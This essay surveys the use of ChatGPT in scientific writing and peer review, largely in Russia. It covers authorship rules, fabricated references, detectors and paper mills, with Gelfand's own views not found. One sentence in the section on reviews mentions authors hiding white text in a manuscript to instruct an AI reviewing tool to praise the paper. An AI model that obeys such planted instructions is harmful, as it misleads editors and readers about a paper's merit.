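# Mikhail Gelfand on ChatGPT in scientific papers and peer review

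## Who Mikhail Gelfand is and what he has said about ChatGPT in science

Mikhail Gelfand, born in Moscow in 1963, is a Russian bioinformatician who studies genomes with statistics and computer programs. He is a professor at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), a graduate university in Moscow, and a member of Academia Europaea. He also co-founded Dissernet, a volunteer network that exposes plagiarism, and has served as a deputy editor-in-chief of Troitsky Variant, a newspaper produced by scientists and science journalists.

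Seven Russian-language searches found no statement by Gelfand on ChatGPT or on AI in scientific writing. They found nothing from him on naming ChatGPT as a coauthor, polishing text with it, invented references, or what journals and reviewers should do. He may well have given his opinion somewhere, since so few searches could easily have missed a lecture, a radio interview or a social media post.

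His scientific career is much better documented. He received his doctorate from Moscow State University in 1993 with a thesis on finding genes in the DNA of higher organisms. In these organisms, the protein-coding part of a gene is usually split into pieces called exons, and the cell cuts out the stretches between them before making the protein. A gene-finding program has to locate those cuts from the DNA sequence. In papers from 1989 and 1990, Gelfand approached this problem using the statistics of the cut sites and coding stretches. In 1996, he, Andrey Mironov and Pavel Pevzner published a different method, spliced alignment, which searches the candidate exons for the chain that best matches a known protein from a related gene. The International Society for Computational Biology elected him a Fellow in 2022. He was making statistical predictions from long strings of symbols decades before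 ChatGPT, but his opinion of chatbots can't be inferred from that work.

Dissernet grew out of the problem of copied dissertations, but its members also look at journals. In July 2023, Troitsky Variant (2023) published the Dissernet team's comparison of Dissernet's "black list" of journals with the "white list" kept by VAK, the state commission that oversees Russian academic degrees. The same issue carried an article by Valentin Bazhanov on a ChatGPT blunder.

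The newspaper dates from 2008. Its editors say that enthusiasts founded it without money from the state or big business, and that it has tens of thousands of readers. The masthead of 5 September 2023 lists the astrophysicist Boris Stern as editor-in-chief and Gelfand and Ilya Mirmov as his deputies.

### Language models, peer review and paper mills

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text that writes by predicting what comes next. Mikhail Burtsev, a Landau fellow at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, told Troitsky Variant (2023) that trainers give the model, say, 3,000 words and have it predict the next one. They repeat this with an enormous number of texts, and the model does nothing else. Burtsev said he was still surprised by how well this works. He thinks that predicting well forces the network to build some internal model of the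 world the texts describe, though he said not everyone shares this view.

He also gave examples of where that internal model failed in 2023. ChatGPT was bad at adding three-digit numbers and could get confused about whether 1/2 is larger than 2/4. Those examples are now dated, since Troitsky Variant's *ИИ в науке* (2026) ("AI in Science") lists success in olympiad mathematics among the newer results of AI. But according to Troitsky Variant's *Как устроена нейросеть* (2026) ("How a Neural Network Works"), all the flagship language models, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, still use the same underlying design, the transformer, which eight researchers published in June 2017. The models differ in their training data, their number of adjustable parameters, and what their developers do to them after the main training.

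A likely continuation of a scientific text is not necessarily true. A sentence or a reference list entry can read exactly like one from a good paper and still be false.

How much this matters depends on what the author uses the model for. In language polishing, the author supplies all the content and the model corrects or translates the wording. In generated text, the model supplies the content as well as the wording. Readers usually can't tell the two apart from the text alone. This is the reason for disclosure, which means stating in the paper which tool the author used and for what.

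Journals check manuscripts through peer review. Before deciding whether to publish, an editor sends the manuscript to other specialists, who look for mistakes and give their advice. Reviewers are mostly unpaid and seldom repeat an experiment, so they have to take a lot on trust. Paper mills exploit that trust. They are businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell authorship of them, so that the buyer is named as someone who contributed to the work and is responsible for it.

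Text comparison, the kind of detection that Dissernet made famous in Russia, can fail on papers written by language models. To prove plagiarism, someone has to find the older text that was copied. That text exists when someone copies a dissertation or a paper mill recycles old papers, but a language model writes new sentences each time, so there may be no original to find.

### The Russian debate from 2023

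In Russia, the argument over ChatGPT took off in early 2023, when a student said he had defended a thesis written with it. By April, two philosophers, Ivakhnenko and Nikolsky (2023), had discussed the case and the academic reaction to it in an editorial in the journal *Higher Education in Russia*, where one of them is editor-in-chief. The subtitle of the editorial, *ChatGPT в высшем образовании и науке* ("ChatGPT in Higher Education and Science"), is "a threat or a valuable resource?"

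A thesis is meant to show what the student can do, so generated text defeats its purpose even if every sentence is correct. Readers of a journal article mostly care whether the result is right and who is responsible for it.

Roman Yankovskiy, a lawyer at HSE University in Moscow, used ChatGPT to write a paper for a law journal with the editorial board's agreement, according to HSE University's *Artificial Case*. Because the editors knew about the experiment, he did not deceive them, but it is also a poor guide to what happens when an author doesn't disclose using ChatGPT.

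In September 2023 Troitsky Variant asked its regular contributors and friends whether a new era was ahead and what AI promised for the century. Most of the answers were calm, and a few touched on writing. Andronik Arutyunov, of the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Control Sciences, looked forward to doing without proofreaders and, at least partly, without translators. He said his English grammar was shaky and he expected these tools to let him write papers in decent English within a year or two. Language polishing is easiest to sympathize with in cases like his, where a researcher has results but lacks the English to present them.

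Others in the same survey were more reserved. The botanist Alexey Oskolsky thought AI could be useful for identifying types of wood, but warned that using it does not in itself add to scientific knowledge and should not be mistaken for doing so. Alexander Markov, a cultural scholar, suggested using neural networks to embarrass people who write in clichés, by showing them that a network can do it just as well. Pavel Amnuel, an astrophysicist and science fiction writer, expected more unverified and unverifiable information on the internet, but thought people could cope with it.

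Burtsev was similarly relaxed in his interview. He argued that people already ignore most of the rubbish online and that anyone with verified sources gets reliable information. This is a reasonable argument for news, but it works less well for science, because journals are supposed to be the verified source. If fabricated papers get into them, readers have no obviously more reliable source to turn to.

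By 2026 the newspaper's tone had become sharper. An article by Oleg Gubarev calling AI a threat to scientific work had received nearly 400 comments by mid-June, though not all were about AI. The editors then published *Искусственный интеллект как роза научной деятельности* (2026), whose title changes Gubarev's *ugroza* (threat) to *roza* (rose). The article was about the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The chatbot DeepSeek wrote most of it, as disclosed in the introduction, although much less is at stake in a newspaper joke than in a research paper.

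In September 2026, Ilya Belykh sorted scientific uses of AI more systematically in Troitsky Variant, asking what would happen if the trained model were removed. Of the instruments he examined, only the modern nanopore sequencer would stop working altogether. It pulls DNA through a tiny pore and needs a neural network to turn the noisy electric current into letters. Belykh put papers written with AI in a group of new and disputed uses, alongside generated virus genomes and AI-designed proteins. He also observed that wherever the output was a scientific claim, a human still made the final judgment. He limited this observation to the cases he had examined, each of which was a specific task rather than the whole path from question to result.

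Chemists drew up the first agreed rules in Russian science for using neural networks to prepare publications, according to Kommersant's *Компас в руках исследователя* (2026) ("A Compass in the Researcher's Hands"). Twenty-four members of the Russian Academy of Sciences wrote an article on the subject. One of them was Yulia Gorbunova, the rector of Skoltech, Gelfand's university. Gorbunova told the newspaper in October that the time had come to discuss the tools because they are already part of life, and compared them to a vacuum cleaner that nobody refuses to use at home.

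### Where Gelfand's own words might be

Gorbunova's article doesn't show what Gelfand thinks, because a rector doesn't speak for every professor on a question like this. Nothing in Troitsky Variant shows it either, because a deputy editor need not agree with what his newspaper prints.

Gelfand is not among those who answered the September 2023 survey, which asked people close to the paper directly about AI. A text search will find his name on the front page, but it seems to be a stray photo caption. It sits beside the name of the mathematician Alexander Bufetov, and the same two names appear on the front page of Troitsky Variant's last issue of 2023, no. 394, which leads with an interview about the origin of life.

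For that December issue's own survey, the editors asked scientists about the year's most important events in their fields, their own work, and their remedy for despair. None of the questions concerned AI, but Eugene Koonin, an evolutionary biologist at the US National Institutes of Health, brought it up. He said that essentially all work on extracting information from large datasets now uses AI, and that this is changing the face of science. Koonin's field is very close to Gelfand's, and the two published a paper together on bacterial genomes in 1997. Koonin was talking about data analysis, however, and did not address who or what should write the paper afterwards.

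Skoltech's *The Center in Media* lists six interviews and discussions with Gelfand. Their titles refer to topics such as cancer, ageing, the genetic code and what ancient bacteria reveal about epidemics, but none mentions AI or ChatGPT. A passing remark on either is probably most likely in *What Can Destroy Us?*, though that conversation could be entirely about microbes.

In September 2026 Gelfand also spoke to the news site Gazeta.Ru, and Monavista Daily reported on the interview in *Биоинформатик Гельфанд рассказал, существуют ли «гены успеха»* (2026). Asked whether there are "genes for success", he is quoted as saying that a comparison of large groups could show some statistical differences but that predicting one person's success is impossible. The report paraphrases him as saying that environment matters far more than genes. For example, someone with the makings of an outstanding mathematician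 may go unnoticed for lack of a good teacher. Neither the quotations nor the paraphrase mentions AI.

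## Polishing, drafting and authorship: what ChatGPT may do in a paper

Drafting, in which a scientist supplies results and notes and ChatGPT turns them into paragraphs, falls between language polishing and text generation. Alexey Naumov's *Как ИИ меняет подходы к научной работе* ("How AI Is Changing Approaches to Scientific Work", 2026) lists all three as things a scientist can now do with a language model.

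Drafting causes a lot of the difficulty because turning results into paragraphs means making choices about content. If an author's table shows two quantities rising together, ChatGPT may write that one drives the other, since papers often put it that way. An author who leaves the sentence in publishes a causal claim that nobody intended. The risk is smaller when the author can check each sentence, as a taxonomist can by comparing a species description with the specimen. Omelko (2026), in *Practical Experience in the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Taxonomic Research*, recommends models for preparing such descriptions as well as for language editing. Omelko thinks the tools can greatly speed up routine work and sometimes improve the presentation, but considers checking mandatory.

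In practice the uses overlap. The student whose thesis set off the Russian debate in 2023 described his method in detail, and Ivakhnenko and Nikolsky quote much of his description. He asked ChatGPT for a plan, found that writing one himself would have been easier, and revised ChatGPT's version on his own. He then asked for the theoretical chapter one subtopic at a time, rewrote the confusing parts and looked up page numbers for the studies. ChatGPT was less useful for the practical chapter, about the company he worked for, because he knew the company much better. The work took 38 hours, and the thesis scored 82% for originality.

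One of his steps only looks like polishing. He took material from another graduate's thesis, ran it through Yandex's translator, asked ChatGPT to rewrite it and adapted the result to his own company. Rewording is harmless when the content is the author's own, but here it hid the fact that he had borrowed the content.

Gelfand has no known statement on any of these uses, but he has been involved with a machine-written paper before. In 2005, the program SCIgen produced a deliberately meaningless English paper in the style of computer science. In 2008, a Russian journal on VAK's list accepted a machine translation of it, which became notorious as *Korchevatel* ("Rooter"). Ivakhnenko and Nikolsky credit Gelfand with provoking this exposure of "creeping madness and hackwork", and add that people at the time saw it mainly as a crisis of peer review. The episode is weak evidence of what he would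 let an author do with ChatGPT, because the hoaxers wanted nonsense and owned up afterwards, while most authors who draft with a model presumably want the paper to be right.

### Why journals refuse ChatGPT as a coauthor

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, at least four articles listed it as an author, according to Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, while publishers rushed to regulate its use. By October 2023, *Using Generative AI for Literature Searches and Scholarly Writing* (Schmidt and Meir, 2023) had reviewed the discussion in news articles, editorials and publishers' position statements.

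Many journals take their rule on AI authorship from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers. At Karazin University in Kharkiv, *Authorship and AI tools* refers authors to COPE's guidance of the same name and bars them from listing a language model, chatbot or image generator as an author or coauthor. A journal at Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute also bases its *Policy on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-enabled technologies* on COPE's recommendations. The journal's editors explain that "authorship entails responsibility for the content of the work", and software can't bear that responsibility.

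The argument has two premises:

1. Anyone named as an author must be able to answer for the paper.
2. A program cannot answer for anything.

If both are true, ChatGPT can't be an author.

The requirement that every author answer for the paper is a convention, and journals don't always apply it strictly. They publish papers whose coauthor died before publication, and in a collaboration of several hundred people hardly anyone could defend every part. But the dead coauthor vouched for the work while alive, and an editor can ask each member of a large collaboration about their own share. Dropping the convention altogether would cause problems, because an editor who learns of a serious error needs somebody to write to.

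Lviv Polytechnic's *AI Usage Policy* gives specific reasons for the claim that a program can't answer for anything. A chatbot can't give final approval of the version for publication or take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the work. It can't "understand" a conflict-of-interest statement and has no legal status to sign one. It also has no affiliation, regardless of who developed it.

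Some of these reasons are better than others. Independent researchers may have no affiliation either, and people disagree about what a model understands. Legal status is a stronger reason because it doesn't depend on ability. A university can discipline a professor who publishes false results, and colleagues can stop trusting them. ChatGPT has no job to lose, and better mathematical ability alone wouldn't change that. A company could in principle agree to take responsibility for what its model wrote, but it usually has no part in the research and would have little reason to do so.

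These reasons rule out listing ChatGPT as an author, but not using it. They also don't establish that the human who signs the paper deserves credit for its ideas, so authors must disclose their use of AI. At Karazin University, they must report any AI tool they used, both in the cover letter and in the paper's acknowledgements and methods sections.

### Cases that test the rule

ChatGPT's help is easiest to accept when a scientist is writing in a second language, partly because it is cheaper than a proofreader. In *Defend Me Against ChatGPT*, the Moscow blogger yegor256 (2023) describes paying proofreaders $20–40 an hour to rewrite more than 350 posts from 2014 onwards. He then replaced the proofreaders with ChatGPT for a few dollars a month. Few people would call the proofreaders his coauthors, and he is still responsible for the posts when ChatGPT does the same work.

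Polishing a paper with ChatGPT still carries a risk, because when a sentence is unclear it may pick a meaning and make it fluent, where a human proofreader could ask what was meant. Authors with the weakest English gain most from this help, but they are also the least likely to notice that "may contribute to" has become "causes".

In Roman Yankovskiy's experiment, ChatGPT went much further than polishing and generated the whole theoretical half of an article for the March issue of the law journal *Zakon*. According to HSE University, Yankovskiy started with general questions, such as whether AI can write an article for a law journal, then asked for clarifications, including specific mistakes that AI makes with legal terms. He compiled the answers and spent a few hours adding headings, cutting down long sentences and lists, and correcting links. The second half explained how he had worked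 with the model, and the article carried a disclaimer.

Yankovskiy, a lawyer, is clearly responsible for the text, since he signed it and the editors knew how he had made it, but how much credit he should get is less clear. HSE University's news service attributes the conclusions of the theoretical half to him, including the point that AI misinterprets legal terms, though it also reports that ChatGPT wrote that entire half. He may well agree with the conclusions, but if his own university's news service credits him with generated sentences, people who cite the article will probably do the same.

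Alexander Poddiakov's June 2026 article in Troitsky Variant was also clearly labelled, but less rigorously checked. Poddiakov, a psychologist, explained that he might garble the mathematics if he retold it himself. So on 17 May he asked DeepSeek to summarize a blog post by Timothy Gowers and the most important and interesting comments on it. He also printed his prompt, which the Karazin rules do not require.

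But his reason for using DeepSeek is also a reason to doubt that he could check its summary. Readers know how the text was produced, but nobody vouches for its mathematics, so disclosure alone would not be enough in a research paper.

### When the model has the idea

Disclosure is harder to do well when a model contributes a result as well as text. Naumov gives a fairly mild example from the researcher S. Bubeck, who uploaded an existing paper to GPT-5 and asked it to improve a condition in the first theorem without adding assumptions. The condition limited the step size, or how far an algorithm moves at each step. GPT-5 produced a proof that raised the limit from 1/L to 1.5/L, where L is a constant measuring how quickly the function's slope can change. People had already posed the problem and proved the first version, so the model made a definite improvement to human work.

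Gowers gave the model more to do. According to DeepSeek's summary in Troitsky Variant, he took problems he believed were open and relatively easy for a human from a paper by Mel Nathanson on additive number theory, which studies sums of whole numbers. He gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro no mathematical hints and only asked it to describe or format its result. In 17 minutes and 5 seconds, the model found a proof that improved an exponential upper bound to a quadratic one, the best possible. On a harder version, it improved an exponential bound to a polynomial one. Isaac Rajagopal of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked that second result and called the idea original and ingenious. Gowers thought the work would make a good chapter in a combinatorics PhD.

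If a student had found these proofs, the student would be their author. Gowers chose the problems, but the model had the mathematical idea. Rajagopal could answer for the harder proof because he checked it, but he didn't think of it. Normally an author both contributes to the work and takes responsibility for it, and here no one fully did both. ChatGPT still can't be an author, because it can't answer for anything. But a paper that listed only human names, with no explanation, would credit those people with an idea they didn't have. The fairest solution is probably to state that the model found the proof and name the person who verified it.

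In laboratory work, the contributions can be divided more finely. In October 2026, Molecule.one and Google connected the language model Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, an automated chemistry platform, and asked for a promising research direction. The regional news site Псковская Лента Новостей (2026) reports in *ИИ и роботизированная лаборатория за месяц открыли новую химическую реакцию* ("AI and a Robotic Lab Discovered a New Chemical Reaction in a Month") that within three days the system proposed removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joining two common chemical components with a carbon bond, all in one vessel.

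On 12 October, Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists adjusted the plan before starting. The first series failed because two ingredients were incompatible. But one of the earliest experiments, which left out the troublesome ingredient, had worked, and the chemists rebuilt the series around it with Gemini and Maria. The system had the idea, but the chemists supervised the work and helped to rescue it, so they have a much better claim to authorship than someone who only typed a question. A paper on this reaction would need to describe what each person and system did, which an author list can't show.

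### The chemists' rules

The 24 chemists from the Russian Academy of Sciences published their rules in the journal *Uspekhi Khimii*. They include two vice-presidents of the academy and the editors-in-chief of several well-known journals, so some of them are in a position to apply the rules themselves. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), in *Семь принципов проверки* ("Seven Principles of Verification"), sets out the seven principles, which the chemists call VALENCE. A researcher should:

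- check facts and references;
- openly state any substantial use of AI;
- keep the model to permitted tasks;
- edit its output carefully;
- not name AI as a coauthor;
- cite sources correctly, and protect rights and confidentiality;
- meet scientific and journal standards.

The permitted tasks include translating, editing and structuring the text. Humans must still draw the scientific conclusions, check the facts and take responsibility for publishing. The chemists also want authors to say that they used AI and why, and to confirm that people checked, edited and approved the whole text. Like the journals, they reject AI as a coauthor because it can't bear scientific or legal responsibility for a publication.

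These rules deal well with polishing but are less clear about drafting, since "structuring" could mean moving paragraphs around or writing them from notes. They do not seem to allow generated content, even with full disclosure. Yankovskiy's article, for example, had a disclaimer, but ChatGPT supplied the conclusions of the theoretical half. The rules are even harder to apply to Gowers's test, because they cover the preparation of articles. A chemist can separate that from the experiment, but in mathematics the proof is most of the article, so a strict reading would bar a correct and original result because of where it came from.

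People can also disagree about what counts as "substantial". Yulia Gorbunova, one of the 24, told Kommersant that nobody is surprised when Word corrects mistakes automatically and that most people already use built-in translators. If nobody has to disclose Word's corrections, it isn't obvious why an author should disclose the same corrections from ChatGPT. Karazin University avoids the question by requiring disclosure of any AI tool, though that could fill papers with statements about trivial uses. A more useful rule would ask for disclosure whenever the model could have changed the meaning, which would include full translation but not spelling corrections.

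All 24 signatories belong to the academy's division of chemistry and materials science, so Gelfand's absence from the list doesn't show what he thinks of the rules.

### Free use or a ban

The case for free use starts from the idea that "The goal of a researcher is to do science, not write papers", a line Guskov (2024) quotes in *Large language models for writing scientific reviews*. Guskov, who heads a laboratory of scientometrics (the statistical study of science), also reports that at least 30% of researchers used language models in 2023. He lists extra ideas, an easier start from a finished draft and better academic writing among the benefits. His slides also cite 40% higher quality for employees who used AI in analytical tasks. That is encouraging, but it may not apply to scientific papers, where a mistake can stay in the literature for years. Writing is also part of doing science. Many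 authors discover that a result doesn't hold up only when they try to explain it, and a fluent draft from ChatGPT can hide the problem.

Yankovskiy argued, more practically, that a ban is hardly possible any more because nobody can distinguish an edited AI text from a human one. He thought quality would hold up if editors and reviewers insisted on novelty, since generated articles had little of it. His point about detection still has force, but the proofs in Gowers's test were new, which weakens his point about novelty.

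By contrast, the editors of the *Journal of Soils and Environment*, in *Бывает ли много интеллекта* ("Can There Be Too Much Intelligence?"), urge authors not to use AI in preparing manuscripts, at least temporarily. Such a pause avoids arguments over what counts as substantial use and gives a journal time to work out its rules.

It also protects readers, who take on much of the work when writing becomes easier. yegor256 enjoys using ChatGPT for his own posts but reports "serious harm" from it when he reads papers that his students wrote with its help. The writer saves hours, but a teacher or an unpaid reviewer then has to work out whether anyone meant what is written.

 

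A ban makes sense for coursework but is harder to defend for journals. Editors who can't detect AI use depend on authors to comply, so a ban mostly takes the tool away from honest authors, including those who need help with their English. Disclosure also depends on honesty, but an honest author only has to add a few sentences.

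## Fabricated references and what journals and reviewers can check

A journal can check a reference list without relying on the author's honesty, by looking up whether each cited work exists. Fabricated references are therefore one of the few faults of generated text that an editor can prove. Gelfand is not known to have commented on them.

### How a model invents a reference

During training, a language model processes a huge number of references but doesn't store them as separate records it can look up. It can usually reproduce a full reference if thousands of papers cite the work in nearly the same words, but if only three papers cite it, the model may retain little more than a link between a surname and a topic.

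Say an author asks ChatGPT for a source on how bats find their way in caves. The model starts the entry with a surname that is common in papers about bats, then adds a title made of words that often appear in such papers and a journal that publishes them. The year, volume and pages follow in the journal's usual format. The DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for each article, comes last. The start of a DOI is easy to get right because all of a publisher's articles share it. The remaining characters are unique to one article, and if the model hasn't learned them, it writes plausible ones instead.

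When a language model writes a reference, nothing checks that the work exists. The model predicts each part from the parts before it, so the parts fit together and the reference looks convincing. The request can also make fabrication more likely. If an author asks for five sources, the most likely answer is a list of five, even when the model has learned only two.

A model can also make mistakes in references to real works. If a reference has six parts and the model reproduces each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six will be right 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the time. About three quarters of the incorrect references will have a single mistake, and a reader could probably still find the work. With several mistakes, it is hard to tell whether the reference is distorted or invented.

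*Za granicami realnosti* ("Beyond the Bounds of Reality"), a Russian article on false references, attributes them to chatbots' inability to reliably recognize which parts of a text are bibliographic data, which leads them to paraphrase what they should copy exactly. If that's right, an author who pastes in a whole manuscript and asks only for better English may get back a slightly different reference list.

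Search tools help because the model can find a real record and write the entry from it. But it may still answer partly from memory, or change the record while retyping it. Search results can also include bad papers. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024) describes a growing number of questionable papers, most likely written with ChatGPT, that Google Scholar readily lists. If a model cites one of them, the reference is real but the paper may be worthless. A model can also cite a sound paper for something the paper doesn't say, and searching for the title won't reveal that.

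### How often it happens

Figures for invented references have varied widely. Vitalii Kharchenko, writing in a periodical of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, reports that only a few of the references generated in a biomedical context were entirely invented, but that the share reached 69% among references requested from ChatGPT. These figures are out of date, since they come from soon after chatbots became popular, but Kharchenko is still worried. He says AI caused little concern when it was a convenient way to improve academic English, but editors now face wholly invented data and bibliographies, which he considers much more dangerous.

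The 69% is the share of references a chatbot invented on request, so it doesn't directly measure how common invented references are in published papers. A journal that prints 100 papers with 40 references each prints 4,000 references. If a tenth of the references in ten of those papers come from such a chatbot and nobody checks them, about 28 of the 4,000 will be invented. That is 0.7% of the total, in up to ten papers.

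Newer tests compare models directly. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) asked three versions of ChatGPT and three of Gemini for references on 25 highly cited topics in ear, nose and throat medicine. They propose using the accuracy of references, which anyone can check, to rate how much misinformation a chatbot produces in general. This is clever, because judging a medical explanation takes an expert. But highly cited topics are probably the easiest case, since those references will appear many times in the models' training data. A chatbot that does well on them could still do badly on an obscure parasite. A correct reference also doesn't guarantee that the sentence citing it is true.

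### Checking a list of four references

One published paper's reference list, which ChatGPT generated or edited, includes these four entries. Only the first work exists.

| Author given | Title | Where it supposedly appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter J | Post-publication peer review: opening up scientific conversation | *Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience*, 2012 |
| Bik EM, STAT News | The dark side of post-publication peer review | STAT News, 2016 |
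| Oransky I | A new kind of watchdog is shaking up research | *Nature*, 2019 |
| Teixeira da Silva JA | The weaponization of publishing (main title only) | *Science and Engineering Ethics*, 2017 |

The identifiers all look fine. Hunter's DOI ends in "fncom.2012.00063", which matches the journal, the year and the article number. The DOI given for Oransky has the form that *Nature* uses for news and comment, and the one for Teixeira da Silva contains the right journal code. A correct format doesn't show that a reference is real, so an editor has to open each DOI and compare the page with the citation. A working link isn't enough, because an invented DOI may lead to somebody else's article instead of nowhere. The STAT entry has only a web address, with a plausible date in it, and if that link fails, the page may just have moved.

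An editor can check a reference better by searching for its exact title, then looking on the journal's or news site's own pages. This turns up Hunter's article but not the other three.

The authors' names are misleading because they belong to real people who write about research integrity. Elisabeth Bik is known for finding manipulated images in papers, and Ivan Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn papers. A reviewer who recognizes the names may well trust the entries more. But a reviewer can also ask the people named whether they wrote the works, and many of those on this list have said publicly that they didn't. The Bik entry also lists a news outlet as a coauthor, though a careless human could make the same mistake.

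Finally, the editor can open the journal issue. The Oransky entry gives volume 571, page 7, and the Teixeira da Silva entry gives volume 23, issue 5, page 1511. Neither cited article is there. This check is slow, but it settles cases where a search engine might have missed something.

### Who should do the checking

Reviewers' spot checks often miss invented references. If three of a paper's 40 references are invented and a reviewer looks up five at random, the chance of missing all three is (35 × 34 × 33) / (40 × 39 × 38), or about 66%. If the reviewer looks up 20, the chance is still about 12%. It makes more sense for the journal to run every reference through a program before review and have a person look at the ones that don't match.

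The program will raise false alarms, especially in Russia. Old books and many Russian articles have no DOI, and the same article may appear under a Cyrillic title, a transliterated one or an English translation. For example, a program that compares the Latin letters of *Za granicami realnosti* with a Cyrillic record will find no match. When an entry has no match, the journal should ask the author about it, and the author can send the first page of the cited work.

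If the author can't produce a cited work, the editor knows at least that nobody checked that entry properly before submission. The experiment may still be sound, because a chemist who is careful in the lab can use a chatbot carelessly. An invented reference also doesn't prove that the reviewers didn't read the paper, as few reviewers look up every citation. It is more embarrassing for them if the invented work is supposed to be an important result in their own field.

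In the title of their letter, *Let's Use ChatGPT for Research*, Abdullah, Anwar and colleagues (2026) ask who is responsible for fictitious citations. They start from the principle that the integrity of biomedical literature depends on verifiable references. Since a chatbot can't answer for a paper, responsibility has to lie with the authors who signed it. A journal could reasonably reject a paper if its central claim relies on an invented source, and ask for a correction if the invented source is incidental and the author explains it.

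Checking references can also help journals enforce disclosure rules. In their rules, the chemists ask authors to confirm that people checked the whole text, and an invented reference shows that this confirmation was wrong, whichever tool produced the reference.

### Detectors of generated text

A detector is meant to recognize generated text from its wording. HSE University's *AI vs AI* describes two systems for finding generated insertions in scientific texts, developed by a team that includes Alexander Shirnin. AIpom combines a decoder, a model that writes text piece by piece, with an encoder, which analyses a given passage. Papilusion uses only encoders and looks for places where a neural network has replaced words with synonyms or summarized the text. The student in the 2023 thesis case did something similar with another graduate's work, so such a tool could catch some copying that ordinary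 plagiarism checks miss.

Flagging a passage is more useful than scoring a whole paper, because an editor can ask the author about that passage. A flag is still only grounds for suspicion, and mistaken suspicions accumulate across many manuscripts.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, 200 of them generated. Its detector catches 80% of the generated ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 160 generated manuscripts and 40 others, so a fifth of its 200 flags are false. It also misses 40 generated manuscripts.

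The result depends heavily on how common generated manuscripts are. If p is their share, s the proportion of them that the detector catches and f the proportion of honest manuscripts it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

If only 50 of the 1,000 manuscripts are generated, the same detector catches 40 of them and wrongly flags about 48 others, so more than half of the accused authors are innocent. Accusations are therefore least reliable at journals where most authors are honest.

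Language polishing makes this worse because it puts a model's wording into honest papers. In the earlier example of a journal with 200 generated manuscripts, 200 of the 800 honest authors might have polished their English with ChatGPT. If the detector flags half of those 200 and 5% of the other 600, it wrongly flags 130 honest papers and correctly flags 160 generated ones. Many of the wrongly flagged authors would be writing in a second language.

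A second detector would help only if it made different mistakes from the first, and two programs trained on similar texts may well make the same ones. If a detector flags a manuscript, the journal can read it more closely or ask for the data, but shouldn't reject it on that basis.

### Reviews written by a model

Reviewers can use ChatGPT too, and editors have the same difficulty proving it. A review is usually much shorter than a paper, so a detector has less text to analyze. A rule against generated reviews would therefore be hard to enforce, like a ban for authors. Editors can do better by asking a reviewer to explain a particular objection. They can also apply the same reference check to any papers the reviewer wants cited, since a generated review may also contain invented works.

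Some researchers have asked whether ChatGPT could help editors directly. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, tested how well it predicts reviewers' decisions. They averaged 30 predictions, because the model can give a different one each time. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce the random variation by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30). But it wouldn't remove an error that all 30 share, such as a preference for fluent abstracts.

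Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that predictions might speed up desk rejections, where an editor turns a manuscript down without sending it to reviewers. This seems a risky place to start, because desk rejections get less human attention than any other decision, so mistakes there are the least likely to be noticed. And if reviewers tend to undervalue papers from little-known universities, even a model that predicts their decisions perfectly will do the same.

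Finding specific errors is a more promising use, because somebody can check each one. In November 2026, Marat Khamadeev reported in an N+1 article, whose title means "Haven't Read It, but I Condemn It", that AI agents had disputed the results of hundreds of scientific papers. Agents are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps. A group of volunteers couldn't easily read that many papers, but people who know the field still have to decide which of the agents' objections are right.

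The same help causes fewer problems when authors use it before submitting, because they can show their own manuscripts to anyone they like and ignore bad suggestions. Grigory Zhigulin (2025), in *Использование AI-инструментов для повышения качества научных публикаций* ("Using AI Tools to Improve the Quality of Scientific Publications"), argues for automated analysis of medical preprints, which are papers shared before peer review. He says it lets authors find shortcomings early, makes it easier for young scientists to start publishing, and spares experienced doctors some routine work. He presents the technology he is recommending, so an independent test would be more convincing.

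A reviewer has less freedom, because the manuscript is confidential and belongs to someone else. The editor should agree to the tool beforehand, and the service must not keep the text or train on it. It also helps if reviewers read the paper and form an opinion first, because a fluent list of objections can distract them from the real problem. They need to verify every point they pass on and tell the editor how they used the model. Authors may also try to exploit the tool, for example by hiding white text in the manuscript that instructs it to praise the paper.

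Under those conditions, AI help could improve many reviews. A model can compare every number in the abstract with the tables, a check that a tired reviewer may skip. The reviewer can then spend that time judging whether the experiment answers the question.

### What Russian journals have to work with

Many Russian journals get their guidance from shared services such as NEICON, which runs the Elpub platform and, according to Zeldina (2026), supports more than 800 journals from Russia and neighbouring countries. NEICON trains editors and offers a free "neuro-assistant" for scientific publishers, so it helps journals use AI as well as regulate it.

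Slides from Elpub (2025) on journal policies refer editors to international bodies, including COPE and the associations of medical editors. They also present the resolution of NIMU-2024, a Russian conference on scientific publishing, which calls AI an integral tool of scientific communication. The *Journal of Soils and Environment*, by contrast, has asked for a pause. The same use of ChatGPT can therefore satisfy one Russian journal and go against another's request.

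A reference check is probably the best place for small journals to start. It takes few resources, doesn't require accusing anyone, and works the same way whether the journal welcomes AI or discourages it.

### Papers that pass every check

A dishonest paper can have a perfect reference list. In July 2025 Troitsky Variant (2025) published Artyom Elyshkin's investigation of a Moscow paper mill that covers subjects such as geology and agriculture. The mill doesn't let its writers produce review articles, for which they could at least read 15 to 30 papers and draw an honest conclusion. It requires original work based on an experiment, although the writers have no way to carry one out. According to its FAQ, they look for existing data from different authors.

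A human can write every word of such an article and cite only real papers, so a reference check would find nothing wrong and an AI detector would have nothing to detect. The editor would need to ask for the raw data, the laboratory records, or the name of the person who did the experiment. Those requests work equally well against generated papers.

Paper mills exist because people buy from them. When a degree, a job or a bonus depends on the number of publications, a paper is worth buying even if nobody ever reads it. ChatGPT makes the paper cheaper to produce but doesn't change why the customer wants it. The argument that pressure to publish is the deeper cause is therefore convincing for paper mills.

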